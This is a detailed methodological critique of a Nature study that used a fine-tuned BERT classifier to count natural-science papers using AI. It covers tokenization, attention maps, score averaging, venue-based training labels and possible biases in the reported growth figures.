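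Rarer words take up more tokens. Gu, Tinn and colleagues (2021) show in *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* that BERT's vocabulary breaks "lymphoma" into four pieces and "acetyltransferase", a type of enzyme, into seven. Dropping the capitals also loses some information. LIME, a tool for explaining a model's predictions, becomes "lime", the same token as the material that farmers spread on acid soil, so the model can distinguish the two only from the surrounding words.

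### Twelve layers of attention

BERT represents each token as a list of 768 numbers. At first these depend only on the token and its position, so "model" starts out much the same in "gradient boosting model" as in "mouse model". Twelve layers of calculation then adjust the numbers based on the rest of the text.

Each layer has twelve *attention heads*. For every token, a head works out how much each token in the text should contribute to the new numbers. It does this in three steps:

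1. From each token's numbers, the head calculates three shorter lists of 64 numbers, called the query, the key and the value.
2. To update "model", it compares the query for "model" with the key for every token. The better the match, the larger the weight that token receives. The weights add up to 1.
3. It averages the values of all the tokens using those weights.

If "boosting" has a weight of 0.6 and "gradient" a weight of 0.3, the result for "model" comes mostly from those two words. In an abstract about laboratory animals, the result for "model" might come mostly from "mouse".

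The twelve heads work in parallel, each with its own learned settings, and together produce 12 × 64 = 768 numbers for each token. After further calculation, these become the input to the next layer. After the twelfth layer, the numbers for the marker at the start incorporate information from the whole text. The standard version of BERT for classification, which the study cites, uses these numbers as a summary of the text.

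### From two outputs to a score

A linear layer on top of BERT reduces the 768 numbers to two. It multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results, plus a constant. It does this once to produce an output for AI and again, with different weights, to produce an output for not AI. A formula called the *softmax* then converts the two outputs into scores that add up to 1:

AI score = eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eⁿ)

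Here *a* is the output for AI, *n* is the output for not AI, and *e* is a constant, about 2.718. Suppose the abstract model's outputs for the kidney paper are *a* = 1 and *n* = −0.75. The AI score is then 2.72 ÷ (2.72 + 0.47), or 0.85. If the title model's outputs are *a* = −1.5 and *n* = 1.5, its AI score is 0.22 ÷ (0.22 + 4.48), or 0.05. The score depends only on the gap between the two outputs, so an abstract with outputs of 3 and 1.25 would also score 0.85.

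Hao and colleagues describe the score as the probability that a paper involves AI assistance. This is true only if the papers being scored resemble the training examples, but AI papers were far more common in the training examples than they are in science as a whole. A score of 0.85 therefore does not mean that 85% of papers with that score use AI.

### Averaging the two scores

The average for the kidney paper is (0.05 + 0.85) ÷ 2, or 0.45. With a cut-off of 0.5, the combined model would miss the paper, even though the abstract model classified it correctly with a score of 0.85. The table compares the kidney paper with three other invented papers.

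| Title score | Abstract score | Average | Label at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.45 | Not AI |
| 0.05 | 0.97 | 0.51 | AI |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.63 | AI |
| 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | Not AI |

At this cut-off, the two scores must add up to at least 1, so a paper with a title score of 0.05 needs an abstract score of at least 0.95. This is a problem for papers that use AI as a tool, because their titles often give the finding and leave out the method. A low score for such a title lowers the average, even though leaving out the method is not evidence against AI use.

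The last row shows how averaging can prevent a false flag. A neuroscience paper called "Learning and memory networks in the sleeping mouse" might get a high title score because of "learning" and "networks". If its abstract is plainly about mice, the low abstract score brings the average down, and the paper isn't flagged.

The title and abstract scores could be combined in other ways. Flagging a paper when either score passes 0.5 would catch the kidney paper but also flag the mouse paper. Giving the abstract three times the weight of the title would raise the kidney paper's average to 0.65 and lower the mouse paper's to 0.25. That would correct the kidney paper's label without flagging the mouse paper, but it would do worse on papers whose abstracts are misleading or incomplete.

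A third option is to give one model the title and abstract together, so it can learn how they relate. To measure the range of topics later in the study, Hao and colleagues combined each title and abstract into a single input of up to 288 tokens for another language model, SPECTER 2.0. They do not explain why they kept the two texts separate when identifying AI papers.

### The missing cut-off

The *Nature* article does not state how high the average must be for the model to flag a paper. The usual rule for two categories is to choose the one with the higher score, which amounts to a cut-off of 0.5. The article mentions an 80% threshold, but it applies to whole journals and conferences during the selection of training examples.

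The study's code is public on GitHub, in the repository tsinghua-fib-lab/AI-Impacts-Science. If the repository includes the program that labeled the papers, it should contain the rule. The article lists five required software packages, none of which can run BERT, so the list may cover only the statistical analysis.

Fine-tuned models often give extreme scores, so when the title and abstract models disagree, their average is often close to 0.5, the usual cut-off. A title score of 0.01 and an abstract score of 0.98 average 0.495, which is just too low for the paper to be flagged. If the title score were 0.03, the average would be 0.505 and the model would flag the paper. Papers that mention AI only in the abstract are therefore likely to average close to the cut-off, so its exact value can affect whether the model flags them.

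Even a small group of such papers could change the results. If one in every 500 papers in the collection had an average between 0.4 and 0.5, lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.4 would flag about 83,000 more papers, an increase of more than a quarter. Hao and colleagues did not publish a chart of the averages, which would show how many papers are in this range.

It is also unclear how many scores make up the final average. Hao and colleagues trained the title and abstract models in two rounds. They write in their supplement that the final results "combine the best models in both stages of fine-tuning", but do not explain how. If they averaged scores from both rounds, each label depends on four scores instead of two.

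### What the length limits cut off

The title model accepts at most 16 tokens and the abstract model at most 256. In standard use, these limits include the start and end markers, so the tokenizer keeps at most 14 tokens of the title and 254 of the abstract and drops the rest.

The study's own title, "Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus", just fits. It has ten words but 13 tokens, because each apostrophe is a token and so is the "s" after the second one.

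Many medical titles are longer, and they often put the method at the end. An invented example is "Predicting thirty-day mortality after cardiac surgery in elderly patients with chronic kidney disease using machine learning". The hyphen counts as a token, so the title is cut off after "kidney" and the model never receives "machine learning". A title that ends with a colon and "a deep learning study" can lose those words too. A title that begins "Deep learning for" keeps its most useful words however long it is.

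The number of words that fit within the 254-token limit depends on the abstract's vocabulary. At an average of 1.4 tokens per word, about 181 words fit, or 60% of a 300-word abstract. A chemistry abstract full of long compound names might average 2 tokens per word, in which case 127 words would fit.

Most abstracts describe their methods before their results, so the limit will often remove only results and conclusions. Abstracts with long introductions are the most likely to lose their methods. If an abstract devotes its first 150 words to the burden of a disease and first mentions a random forest at word 190, the model in the 300-word example never receives the term. The limit may also remove the mention of AI from papers in which it has a supporting role. For example, an abstract might describe a long series of laboratory experiments and add near the end that a neural network confirmed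 the pattern.

Cutting off the end of an abstract can also prevent a false positive. Some abstracts end by suggesting that future studies could use machine learning, and a model that received this sentence might flag the paper even though it did not use machine learning.

BERT can handle up to 512 tokens, so Hao and colleagues could have doubled the limit for abstracts. They probably kept the lower limit to save computation. Each attention head compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons, and the collection has 41.3 million abstracts. The title limit is harder to explain, since even 32 tokens would have required little computation. Hao and colleagues do not report how many titles and abstracts exceeded the limits.

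### General BERT or SciBERT

The study's version of BERT was trained on Wikipedia and several thousand books. *SciBERT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2019, has the same structure but was trained on 1.14 million scientific papers, 82% of them biomedical and 18% in computer science. That mix seems a good match for a study that looks for computer science terms in a collection dominated by medicine and biology.

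SciBERT also has its own vocabulary, which shares only 42% of its tokens with BERT's. According to Gu and colleagues, SciBERT splits "acetyltransferase" into two tokens instead of BERT's seven. More of a technical abstract would therefore fit into 256 tokens.

Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019), who developed SciBERT, fine-tuned it and BERT on a range of scientific language tasks. SciBERT averaged 79.3 out of 100 and BERT 77.2, but the gap varied widely by task. When the models sorted citations by purpose, such as giving background or comparing results, SciBERT scored 71.0 and BERT 63.9. When they sorted paper titles into seven fields, the scores were almost equal, at 65.7 and 65.4.

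The title task is closer to the one in the *Nature* study, and it had tens of thousands of training examples, while the citation task had fewer than 2,000. Pretraining on scientific text helps less when there are many training examples. Hao and colleagues had hundreds of thousands, and many of the most important phrases, such as "neural network" and "machine learning", consist of ordinary words. SciBERT would probably have improved their results only slightly, mostly on abstracts full of technical terms.

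Others, including Ding and colleagues, chose SciBERT for similar work. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, uses it in its code repository *ai-relevant-papers* to identify publications about developing and applying AI. Hao and colleagues cite SciBERT, and their topic analysis uses SPECTER 2.0, a model derived from SciBERT, but they do not say why they preferred general BERT for the sorting. They could have compared BERT and SciBERT by running both on the 1,320 papers their experts labeled.

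### What the attention maps show

To show how their model reaches its answers, Hao and colleagues published *attention maps* for five papers. These maps display the average strength of attention on each word in the title and the abstract. Four of the papers are correctly flagged:

| Paper | Words with substantial attention |
|---|---|
| Brain-scan study, *PNAS*, 2006 | "independent component analysis" |
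| Planning of chemical syntheses, *Nature*, 2018 | "neural network" |
| AlphaFold, *Nature*, 2021 | "neural network" |
| Protein structure prediction, *Science*, 2023 | "large language model" |

The chemistry paper has "deep neural networks and symbolic AI" in its title, and the 2023 protein paper has "language model". The other two titles do not name an AI method. In the brain-scan paper's title, *Consistent resting-state networks across healthy subjects*, "networks" means groups of brain regions that are active together. The model still flagged both papers, so it can flag a paper whose title omits the method. Their title scores might show whether "networks" and "AlphaFold" helped, but the Evans team did not publish them.

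The model wrongly classified the fifth paper as using AI. *Representing and communicating deep uncertainty in climate-change assessments*, by Kandlikar, Risbey and Dessai, appeared in a French geoscience journal in 2005, although the caption of the attention map gives 2006. The map shows substantial attention on "representing" and "deep", and Hao and colleagues blame this for the misclassification. AI researchers use "representation learning" for methods that discover useful features in data, and "deep" for neural networks with many layers. In climate research, "deep uncertainty" means that experts cannot agree on how likely the possible outcomes are.

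The surrounding words, "uncertainty" and "climate-change", should have helped the model avoid this error. If the authors' explanation is right, the model sometimes behaves like a keyword list. Geology would be especially prone to this error, since geologists write about deep earthquakes, deep water and the deep mantle. Hao and colleagues conclude from their model's F1-score that such cases are rare. Searching the flagged geology papers for those that contain "deep" but no recognizable AI method would check this more directly.

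The maps are weak evidence about why the model flagged a paper. They show which words contributed information, but not whether those words raised or lowered the score. Strong attention on "uncertainty" could mean that the word lowered it. A map that averages over many heads also hides the differences between them. Attention can also go to tokens that carry little meaning. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) found that in layers 6 to 10 of BERT, before fine-tuning, more than half of the attention went to the markers that separate or end texts.

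Researchers disagree about how far attention can explain a model's decisions. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested older language models and found that they could often change the attention weights drastically without changing the prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that the learned weights can still be meaningful even if other weights are possible, and that whether attention explains a decision depends on what one expects of an explanation. On either view, the attention maps can suggest which words to investigate, but they cannot establish that those words caused the label.

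A better test would be to change the words and score the paper again. The climate title could become "Describing and communicating severe uncertainty in climate-change assessments", with the same substitutions in the abstract. If the average fell below the cut-off, the original words caused the flag. If it barely moved, something else did, perhaps the paper's vocabulary of probability and uncertainty, which is also used in much of machine learning. Hao and colleagues do not report such a test.

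## Training the model without hand-labelled papers

Hao and colleagues used the place of publication to label papers for fine-tuning BERT. They labelled papers from journals and conferences devoted to AI as AI papers, the positive examples, and used a random sample of other papers as negative examples. They had no ready-made collection of labelled papers, and reading the 317,200 papers in their first training set would have taken about 5,300 hours at one minute each.

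The positive label is fairly trustworthy, because the editors and reviewers of an AI journal or conference have decided that each paper belongs there. CSET's *Identifying AI Research* relies on the same judgement, though it uses papers from top AI conferences to evaluate a classifier. The negative label is weaker, because reviewers at a heart journal judge whether a paper is good cardiology and may accept it whether or not it uses a neural network.

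### Stage 1: eight AI venues

Researchers call a journal or conference a *venue*. For the first round of training, Hao and his coauthors chose eight:

- four journals: *Nature Machine Intelligence*, *Machine Learning*, *Artificial Intelligence* and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*
- four conferences: ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI

They took every paper from these venues that also belonged to at least one of the six natural-science disciplines, which gave them 26,165 positives. Some of these papers probably have little to do with natural science, since OpenAlex assigned its subject tags generously. A paper on "genetic algorithms", an optimization technique loosely modelled on evolution, could easily get a biology tag.

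The list omits NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The positives may also include a larger share of conference papers than the authors intended, because three of the four journals belong to Elsevier or Springer Nature, whose abstracts are often missing from OpenAlex.

For the negatives, the team drew what they describe as a random 1% of the remaining papers in the six disciplines, 291,035 in all.

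### Stage 2: more venues, chosen by the model

Eight venues are a small part of AI publishing, so the team used the stage 1 model to find others. They ran it on all of OpenAlex, including computer science, and averaged the scores of each venue's papers. A venue counted as an AI venue if its average was above 80% and it had more than 100 papers. The minimum size matters because a venue with five papers could reach a high average by chance.

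They also added any venue with "machine learning" or "artificial intelligence" in its name, regardless of its average score. Six of the original eight venues qualify by name. The other two, *Nature Machine Intelligence* and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), have neither phrase in their names and had to qualify by score.

The team then collected positives from the longer list of venues, drew new negatives from the remaining papers, and continued training the stage 1 model on the new examples.

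| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | 26,165 | 31,311 |
| Negative examples | 291,035 | 231,258 |
| Negatives per positive | 11.1 | 7.4 |
| Papers for training (90%) | 285,480 | 236,312 |
| Papers for validation (10%) | 31,720 | 26,257 |

The first two rows are the published counts, and the other rows are calculated from them. The longer list of venues added only 5,146 positives, an increase of a fifth.

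### Fewer negatives than 1%

There are fewer negatives than the 1% described, which would be about 413,000 of the 41.3 million papers. Stage 1 has 291,035 negatives, or 0.7% of the collection, and stage 2 has 231,258, or less than 0.6%. Removing the AI venues from the pool cannot explain the gap, because their papers make up less than 0.1% of the collection. It also cannot explain why stage 2 has about 60,000 fewer negatives than stage 1.

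The article gives no reason. The team may have discarded some papers after sampling, for example those with very short abstracts, but then they must have discarded more in stage 2. Or they may have drawn the samples from an earlier copy of the data, but that copy would have to be smaller than the final collection, and the collection in the first preprint was larger. The sampling step in the study's code might explain why, if the public repository includes it.

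The shortfall is harmless if the missing papers are a random selection, since 231,258 papers are plenty to represent ordinary science. It would matter if a filter had removed mostly one kind of paper, such as older ones, because the model would then have had fewer examples of that kind to learn from.

### Repeating the positive examples

With 11 negatives for every positive, a model could be right on 92% of the stage 1 examples by calling everything "not AI". To prevent this, the team used *bootstrap sampling* on the positives. They drew positive papers at random, putting each one back after drawing it, until they had as many positives as negatives. Each positive therefore appears about 11 times on average in stage 1 and about 7 times in stage 2. The number varies by chance, and in stage 2 about 17 of the 28,000 positives in the training set would probably never be drawn.

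Repeating a paper adds no information about AI, but it changes the scores. With equal numbers on both sides, an ideal model would score a text as follows:

score = p ÷ (p + q)

Here *p* is the share of AI-venue papers that read like this text, and *q* is the share of ordinary papers that do. The score is above 0.5 when *p* is greater than *q*.

Suppose that 1 in 200 papers in the AI venues, and 1 in 2,000 elsewhere, are hospital studies that use a random forest to predict which patients will die. The whole collection would then include about 130 of these studies in AI venues and 20,600 in other journals. More than 99% would be outside the AI venues, but the model would still flag them because the ideal score is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.0005), or 0.91.

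Without the repetition, the stage 1 data would contain about 131 such papers labelled AI and 146 labelled not AI. The ideal score for them would be 0.47, just under the usual cut-off of 0.5. The resampling therefore makes the model much more likely to flag applied papers.

It also makes false positives more likely. If papers on a purely statistical technique were ten times as common in AI venues as elsewhere, they would get the same score of 0.91. This may be one reason older statistical methods appear so often among the flagged papers.

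### Thirty epochs and the choice of a model

In each stage, the team set aside a random 10% of the examples as a *validation set* and trained the model on the other 90%. Each stage ran for 30 *epochs*, or passes through the training examples. By the end of stage 1, the model had trained on each positive about 330 times on average and each negative 30 times.

BERT's developers recommended two to four epochs for fine-tuning, far fewer than the 30 used here. After too many epochs, a model may start to memorize individual papers, so that it does very well on the training examples and worse on new ones. To guard against this *overfitting*, the team compared versions of the model by their F1-score on a validation set of papers held back from training, and kept the best one. If performance peaked at epoch 4, the other 26 epochs would have used extra computing time without making the chosen model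 worse.

The article describes the team dividing the data before repeating the positives, which is the right order. If they had repeated the positives first, copies of the same paper would have ended up on both sides of the split, and the model could have scored well by memorizing them.

### The case for venue labels

The design takes almost no human time because a person only has to choose eight venues and two thresholds. The training set can be as large as the venues allow. The design also needs no list of AI keywords, not even of terms that went out of fashion decades ago.

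Venue labels suit a study that begins in 1980, because AI had its own journals and conferences by then. IJCAI first met in 1969, and *Artificial Intelligence* began publication in 1970. For recent work, the subject categories on the preprint site arXiv are a good alternative, and they are more precise than journal names because they describe individual papers. But CSET notes that papers in the AI-related categories only began to appear there around 2010. A model trained on them would have had few examples of the expert systems and knowledge bases that dominated the early lists of methods.

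Other researchers could use the published rules to rebuild the training set, except for the random sample. They could also replace a venue and retrain the model to see how much the results depend on the choice of venues. This would be much harder to test with hand-made labels.

### Training on method papers to find applied papers

The main objection is that the positive training examples are the wrong kind of AI paper. ICML and ICLR mostly publish new methods, while Hao and colleagues wanted to find scientists who use AI to study cells, rocks or patients. They excluded computer science and mathematics from their collection to keep method papers out, but trained their model largely on method papers that also had a natural-science tag.

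AI conference papers and science papers that use AI share their most important terms. "Convolutional neural network" is as good a sign of AI in a radiology journal as at ICML. But the papers differ in emphasis and style. An AI conference abstract often proposes a method, names the standard datasets and reports that the method outperforms earlier ones. A biology abstract might read: "Cells lacking the protein divided more slowly. We counted divisions in 4,000 images with a trained segmentation network." Most of that text resembles ordinary biology, and only the words "trained segmentation network" suggest AI.

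The model is therefore probably better at finding papers mainly about AI than papers that use it in a supporting role. This could affect the study's findings as well as its count of AI papers, because a biologist who writes a whole paper around a neural network may differ in training, collaborators and choice of topic from one who uses standard software to count cells.

Stage 2 helps a little. The rule about names admits journals such as *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* and *Machine Learning: Science and Technology*, which publish applied work. The 80% rule helps less, because most applied papers appear in journals that also publish much other research. If 70% of the papers in a medical-imaging journal used AI, and the stage 1 model gave those papers an average of 0.95 and the others 0.05, the journal's average would be 0.68. The journal would fail the 80% rule, and its AI papers could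 then be included among the negatives.

Positives and negatives also differ in ways that have nothing to do with AI. AI conferences have grown greatly in recent years, so the positives are probably newer on average than the negatives, which come from the whole period since 1980. A model might then treat recent vocabulary, such as "COVID-19", as slight evidence of AI, and slightly exaggerate the growth of AI use. Choosing negatives from the same years and disciplines as the positives would remove these differences, but the article does not mention such matching.

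### AI papers among the negatives

The negatives are a random sample of ordinary papers, so some of them use AI. If the share is 0.75%, the share the finished model flagged, then about 2,200 of the 291,035 negatives in stage 1 and about 1,700 of those in stage 2 are really AI papers. The true numbers could be higher, because the model misses some AI papers. Castro-Torres and colleagues found AI methods in 2.1% of the *PLOS ONE* abstracts they examined, and at that rate stage 1 would have about 6,100 mislabelled negatives.

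Even 6,100 wrong labels may do limited damage, because the training data also includes 26,165 positives, each repeated 11 times. The hospital studies above scored 0.91 even though the negatives included 146 of them. The wrong labels do the most harm to kinds of AI research that rarely appear in AI venues. For example, if experiments based on AlphaFold structures make up 1 in 10,000 ordinary papers but only 1 in 50,000 papers in AI venues, their ideal score is 0.17, and further training on the same examples would not raise it.

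Stage 2 corrects almost none of the mislabelled papers. When a venue joins the list, its papers become positives, but the new venues contributed only about 5,100 papers. At stage 1's sampling rate, about 36 of those would have been among the negatives. The other mislabelled papers came from ordinary journals, which stage 2 samples again.

### How errors carry over from stage 1

Averaging scores over a whole venue cancels out random mistakes. If the stage 1 model wrongly gives a high score to one geology paper in 500, no geology journal will average anywhere near 80%.

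Consistent mistakes do not cancel out. Suppose the stage 1 model gives high scores to anything about fuzzy sets, which are mathematical sets that an object can partly belong to. AI researchers have often used them, but so have mathematicians with no interest in AI. A journal on fuzzy sets could average 85% and be classed as an AI venue. All its papers with a natural-science tag would then count as positives, and stage 2 would reinforce the mistake. Machine-learning researchers use the term *self-training* for training a model partly on labels from its own earlier output.

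The small number of new papers limits the damage. If all the positives from stage 1 stayed in, as seems likely, the new papers make up 16% of the positives in stage 2. Even if all of them were wrong, the other 84% would still come from the original eight venues. A list of the added venues with their averages would let readers look for mistakes of this kind.

Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2024) also used two stages to build DeepDiveAI, a dataset of AI-related papers, but they added labels from a second model. They first trained an LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes text one word at a time, on examples chosen by experts, and used it to make a rough selection of papers. Qwen2.5 Plus, a large language model from Alibaba, then labelled a random 10% of the selected papers, and they trained a BERT classifier on those labels to refine the selection. Qwen may also make mistakes, but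 not necessarily the same ones as the LSTM. If the LSTM tended to wrongly select papers on fuzzy sets, Qwen's labels could correct that. The method cannot recover an AI paper that the LSTM rejected, because Qwen labelled only papers from the rough selection.

### What the validation score measures

The validation papers are also labelled by venue, so the F1-score used to choose the best model measures how well a model recognizes papers from AI venues. In stage 1, the validation set has about 2,617 positives and 29,103 negatives, and roughly 218 of the negatives are really AI papers. A perfect detector of AI use would flag those 218 too, and each would count as a mistake, giving the detector a precision of 92% and an F1-score of 0.96. A model that flagged only papers from AI venues would score 1, even though it missed every applied paper in an ordinary journal. Choosing a model by this score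 therefore slightly favours models that are worse at detecting AI use.

AI papers are also far more common in the validation set than in the full collection. A hypothetical model that finds 95% of AI papers and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others would have an F1-score of 0.95 on the stage 1 validation set, where 8% of the papers are positives. On the full collection, where 0.75% are AI papers, its score would be 0.73 because it would wrongly flag about 205,000 non-AI papers. A developer who chose models by their validation scores could easily accept too many false positives.

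The team divided the data at random again for stage 2, so many positives in the new validation set had probably been training examples in stage 1. If all the stage 1 positives stayed in the data, this is true of about three quarters of the validation positives. The model had already trained on those papers for 30 epochs and may have memorized some. The 80% rule also admits venues whose papers the stage 1 model already found easy to recognize. Hao and colleagues chart performance rising over the two stages, but a higher score in stage 2 could partly reflect an easier test.

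None of this affects the published F1-score of 0.875, which comes from comparing the model's labels with those of the twelve expert readers. They labelled papers from the six disciplines without using the venue as the answer.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled papers

The training data consist of some known AI papers and many papers whose status nobody has checked. Machine-learning researchers call learning from such data *positive-unlabelled learning*, and they have several methods for it.

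One is to correct the scores afterwards. Charles Elkan and Keith Noto showed in 2008 how to do this if the known positives are a random sample of all positives. Train a model on the original proportions to estimate the probability that a paper comes from an AI venue, then divide by the share of all AI papers that come from such venues:

probability of AI = probability of AI venue ÷ share of AI papers in AI venues

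If 10% of AI papers appear in AI venues, a paper with an 8% chance of appearing in an AI venue has an 80% chance of being an AI paper.

The condition fails badly here because AI venues attract method papers. By the study's counts, roughly 8% of AI papers come from the eight venues. The hospital studies have only a 0.6% chance of coming from one, and dividing that by 8% gives them about an 8% probability of using AI, although all of them do. A typical ICML paper might have a 90% chance, and the same division gives an impossible 1,100%. For applied papers, the team's resampling works better than this correction.

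Another approach is to clean the negatives before the final round of training. A first model scores the unlabelled papers, and the researchers keep only those with low scores as negatives. The team could have done this with little extra work, since their stage 1 model had already scored every paper. But this method discards difficult negatives along with hidden AI papers. It would probably have removed the climate paper on "deep uncertainty", from which the model could have learned that "deep" is not always a sign of AI.

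Research on patents has run into the same problem. Wu, Min and colleagues report in *Data and methods for identifying artificial intelligence-related patents*, published in *Research Policy*, that widely used ways of finding AI patents perform poorly. They built better training data with a method inspired by positive-unlabelled learning, using the subject codes that patent offices assign to each patent under the Cooperative Patent Classification. Models trained on this data did substantially better than existing ones, including those of the US Patent and Trademark Office. The codes describe individual patents, so they are more informative than a journal's name. OpenAlex's subject tags might have served a similar purpose in the *Nature* study. For example, a paper tagged "convolutional neural network" could have been treated as too doubtful to use as a negative example.

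People can also label the difficult cases. *Automated Neural Patent Landscaping in the Small Data Regime* (2024) describes a tool that picks out the patents a model is least sure about. The researchers trained a model on 938 examples, half of them easy and half close to the boundary between AI and not AI, and ran it on 2 million other patents. Students then labelled about 100 patents each, and the tool retrained the model after every ten labels and chose new patents to show them. Labels on difficult cases help the model most, whereas most papers in a random sample of natural science are so far from AI that a model learns little from them.

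The *Nature* study would have benefited from a little hand-labelling. If the stage 1 model scored 1% of the stage 2 negatives above 0.5, a person checking those papers would have had about 2,300 to read, which would take 39 hours at one minute each. This check would have moved many of the AI papers hidden among the negatives to the positive set, while keeping the difficult negatives.

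## What the model counted, and how far the growth can be trusted

The model flagged 310,957 of the 41,298,433 papers (0.75%) as using AI. Hao and colleagues report that between 1980 and 2025 the share of flagged papers grew 10.7-fold in geology, the slowest of the six disciplines, and 51.9-fold in biology, the fastest. The share of AI-adopting researchers, those with at least one flagged paper, grew even more, ranging from 135-fold in geology to 362-fold in physics.

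The article's text gives no yearly shares, though the source data published with it should give exact values. The article's close-up charts for December 2020 to March 2025 have axes marked up to 2% for papers and 15% for researchers, so the latest shares are probably roughly that size. Papers from 2023 onward make up 12% of the collection. If the model flagged 2% of them, that would be about 96,000 papers, or 31% of all flagged papers, and the share among older papers would be 0.59%.

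The rise is much too large to be due to chance. Hao and colleagues used a Cochran–Armitage test, which checks whether a share trends upward or downward over time. The test statistic, Z, was 349 in geology and 1,389 in biology, while a value above 2 is unlikely to arise by chance. But the test uses the model's labels as they are, so it cannot detect a change in how often the model mislabels papers.

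### Three eras

Hao and colleagues divide the period into a machine learning era (1980–2014), a deep learning era (2015–2022) and a generative AI era (from 2023). They start in 1980 because that decade produced landmark work on backpropagation, a way of calculating how to adjust each number in a neural network to reduce the network's errors. They chose 2015 because of ResNet, a design that made it practical to train networks with very many layers. The third era follows the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

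These boundaries are rough. The study's charts and lists of methods put the first boundary at the end of 2015 instead of the beginning. It could also reasonably be set at 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Moving a boundary would change only the growth rates of the eras, not any paper's label or the total growth since 1980.

The team fitted an exponential curve to each era and found that growth in every discipline was faster in each era than in the one before. The fits use 543 monthly shares, but only 27 are from the generative AI era, so that era's growth rate is the least certain.

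Growth stayed on its earlier trend for a while after ChatGPT appeared, then accelerated markedly across the disciplines. Hao and colleagues attribute the delay to the time scientists needed to adopt the new tools and get their papers through peer review.

That is plausible, but generative AI may not account for all of the acceleration. In 2023, 2024 and 2025, flagged papers still mentioned convolutional neural networks and support vector machines more often than any other method, while large language models rose from sixth place to third. Some of the new papers also test or discuss chatbots without using them for research, and the model tends to flag those too. Finally, the chart showing the acceleration plots the monthly increase in the share, and that increase gets larger even when the growth rate is constant. At 1% growth a month, a share of 1% rises by 0.01 percentage points, but a share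 of 2% rises by 0.02 points.

### False alarms make growth look smaller

Suppose the true share of AI papers rises from 0.02% in 1980 to 2% in 2025, a 100-fold increase. The model finds every AI paper, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others throughout the period. The measured share is then 0.12% in 1980 and 2.1% in 2025, so the growth appears to be about 17-fold. It appears smaller than it is because false alarms outnumber real AI papers five to one in 1980 but add little to the 2025 share.

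A constant false-alarm rate can also make steady growth appear to accelerate. The table continues the example, with the true share growing at the same rate every year.

| Period | True growth per year | Measured growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2015 | 10.8% | 5.6% |
| 2015–2023 | 10.8% | 9.8% |
| 2023–2025 | 10.8% | 10.2% |

False alarms could therefore explain some of the acceleration between the study's first two eras. They would explain very little of the acceleration after 2023, because by then real AI papers far outnumber them in this example.

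False alarms might also explain much of the difference in growth between geology and biology. If the true share rose from 0.02% to 2% in both disciplines, a false-alarm rate of 0.18% in geology and 0.019% in biology would produce the growth that the study reports. False alarms are likely in geology because geologists often use "deep" in its ordinary sense. When Hao and colleagues compared the model's labels with those of their expert readers, its F1-scores for geology papers from before 2015 were among the lowest, although missed papers could also explain the low scores.

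But geologists may have started using AI early. Researchers built PROSPECTOR, an expert system for finding ore deposits, in the 1970s, and expert systems and knowledge bases are the only methods the study lists for geology in 1980–1990. If geology already had a fair number of AI papers in 1980, its share would tend to grow by a smaller multiple.

Someone could settle this by reading the early geology papers that the model flagged. If geology's share was near 2% in 2025, it was about 0.19% in 1980. The collection averages about 53,000 geology papers per year, with fewer in the early years, so the model would have flagged at most about a hundred for 1980. Such small numbers also make the growth figure less certain. If the model flagged 24 papers in the starting year, for example, five more would reduce 10.7-fold growth to 8.9-fold, and five fewer would raise it to 13.5-fold.

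The published growth figures also limit how much of the share flagged in 2025 a constant false-alarm rate could explain. Even if every geology paper flagged in 1980 was a mistake, the same error rate would account for only 1/10.7 of the 2025 share, or 9%. In biology it would account for 2%. False alarms could explain most of the growth only if they had become much more common over the years.

### Missed papers and missing papers

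Missed papers do not distort the growth estimate if the model misses the same proportion every year. If it finds 60% of AI papers each year, a true rise from 0.02% to 2% would be measured as a rise from 0.012% to 1.2%, which is still 100-fold.

Recall has probably changed, though. Scientists tend to stop mentioning a tool in the abstract once it becomes routine, just as few now mention that they used a computer. If recall fell from 80% in 1980 to 40% in 2025, the model would measure 100-fold growth as 50-fold. Faulty abstracts, which are more common among older papers, inflate the measured growth, but probably by less than a fifth.

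Measured against the expert readers' labels, the model's F1-scores for the three eras are similar, at 0.852, 0.896 and 0.892, so a collapse in its performance is unlikely. But a rise in precision could offset a fall in recall and leave the F1-score about the same, so separate precision and recall figures for each era would be more useful.

The mix of journals could also affect the measured growth. If OpenAlex lost more Elsevier and Springer Nature abstracts from some years than from others, and those publishers' journals carry more or less AI research than the rest, the share of AI papers would change even if scientists' use of AI did not. Hao and colleagues repeated their analyses of citations, careers and topics on the 23.6 million papers that also appear in Web of Science, a more selective database. Their published charts for that subset do not show the growth of AI, which would be easy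 to add because the papers are already labeled.

### Old statistics under a new name

Growth looks too large if authors start to describe old methods as AI. Suppose that 2% of papers use logistic regression or principal component analysis in both 1980 and 2025, and that none of these papers involves any other AI. In 1980 nobody calls these methods machine learning, but by 2025 a fifth of the papers do. Meanwhile, the share of papers using newer kinds of AI rises from 0.05% to 1%. The measured growth depends on how the model treats the statistical papers:

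| Which statistical papers count as AI | Share in 1980 | Share in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05% | 1% | 20-fold |
| Those that mention machine learning | 0.05% | 1.4% | 28-fold |
| All | 2.05% | 3% | 1.5-fold |

The first and last rows apply the same rule in both years, so either could be a fair answer, depending on the definition of AI. The middle row mixes the two definitions, and a model that learned from the wording of AI papers is likely to produce a result close to that row.

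The study's lists of methods may show such relabelling. Logistic regression is among the ten most frequent methods in flagged papers for 1980–1990. It is absent from the next seven lists, which cover 1991 to 2023, and returns in tenth place in 2024 and 2025. Doctors used the technique throughout, and it did not change.

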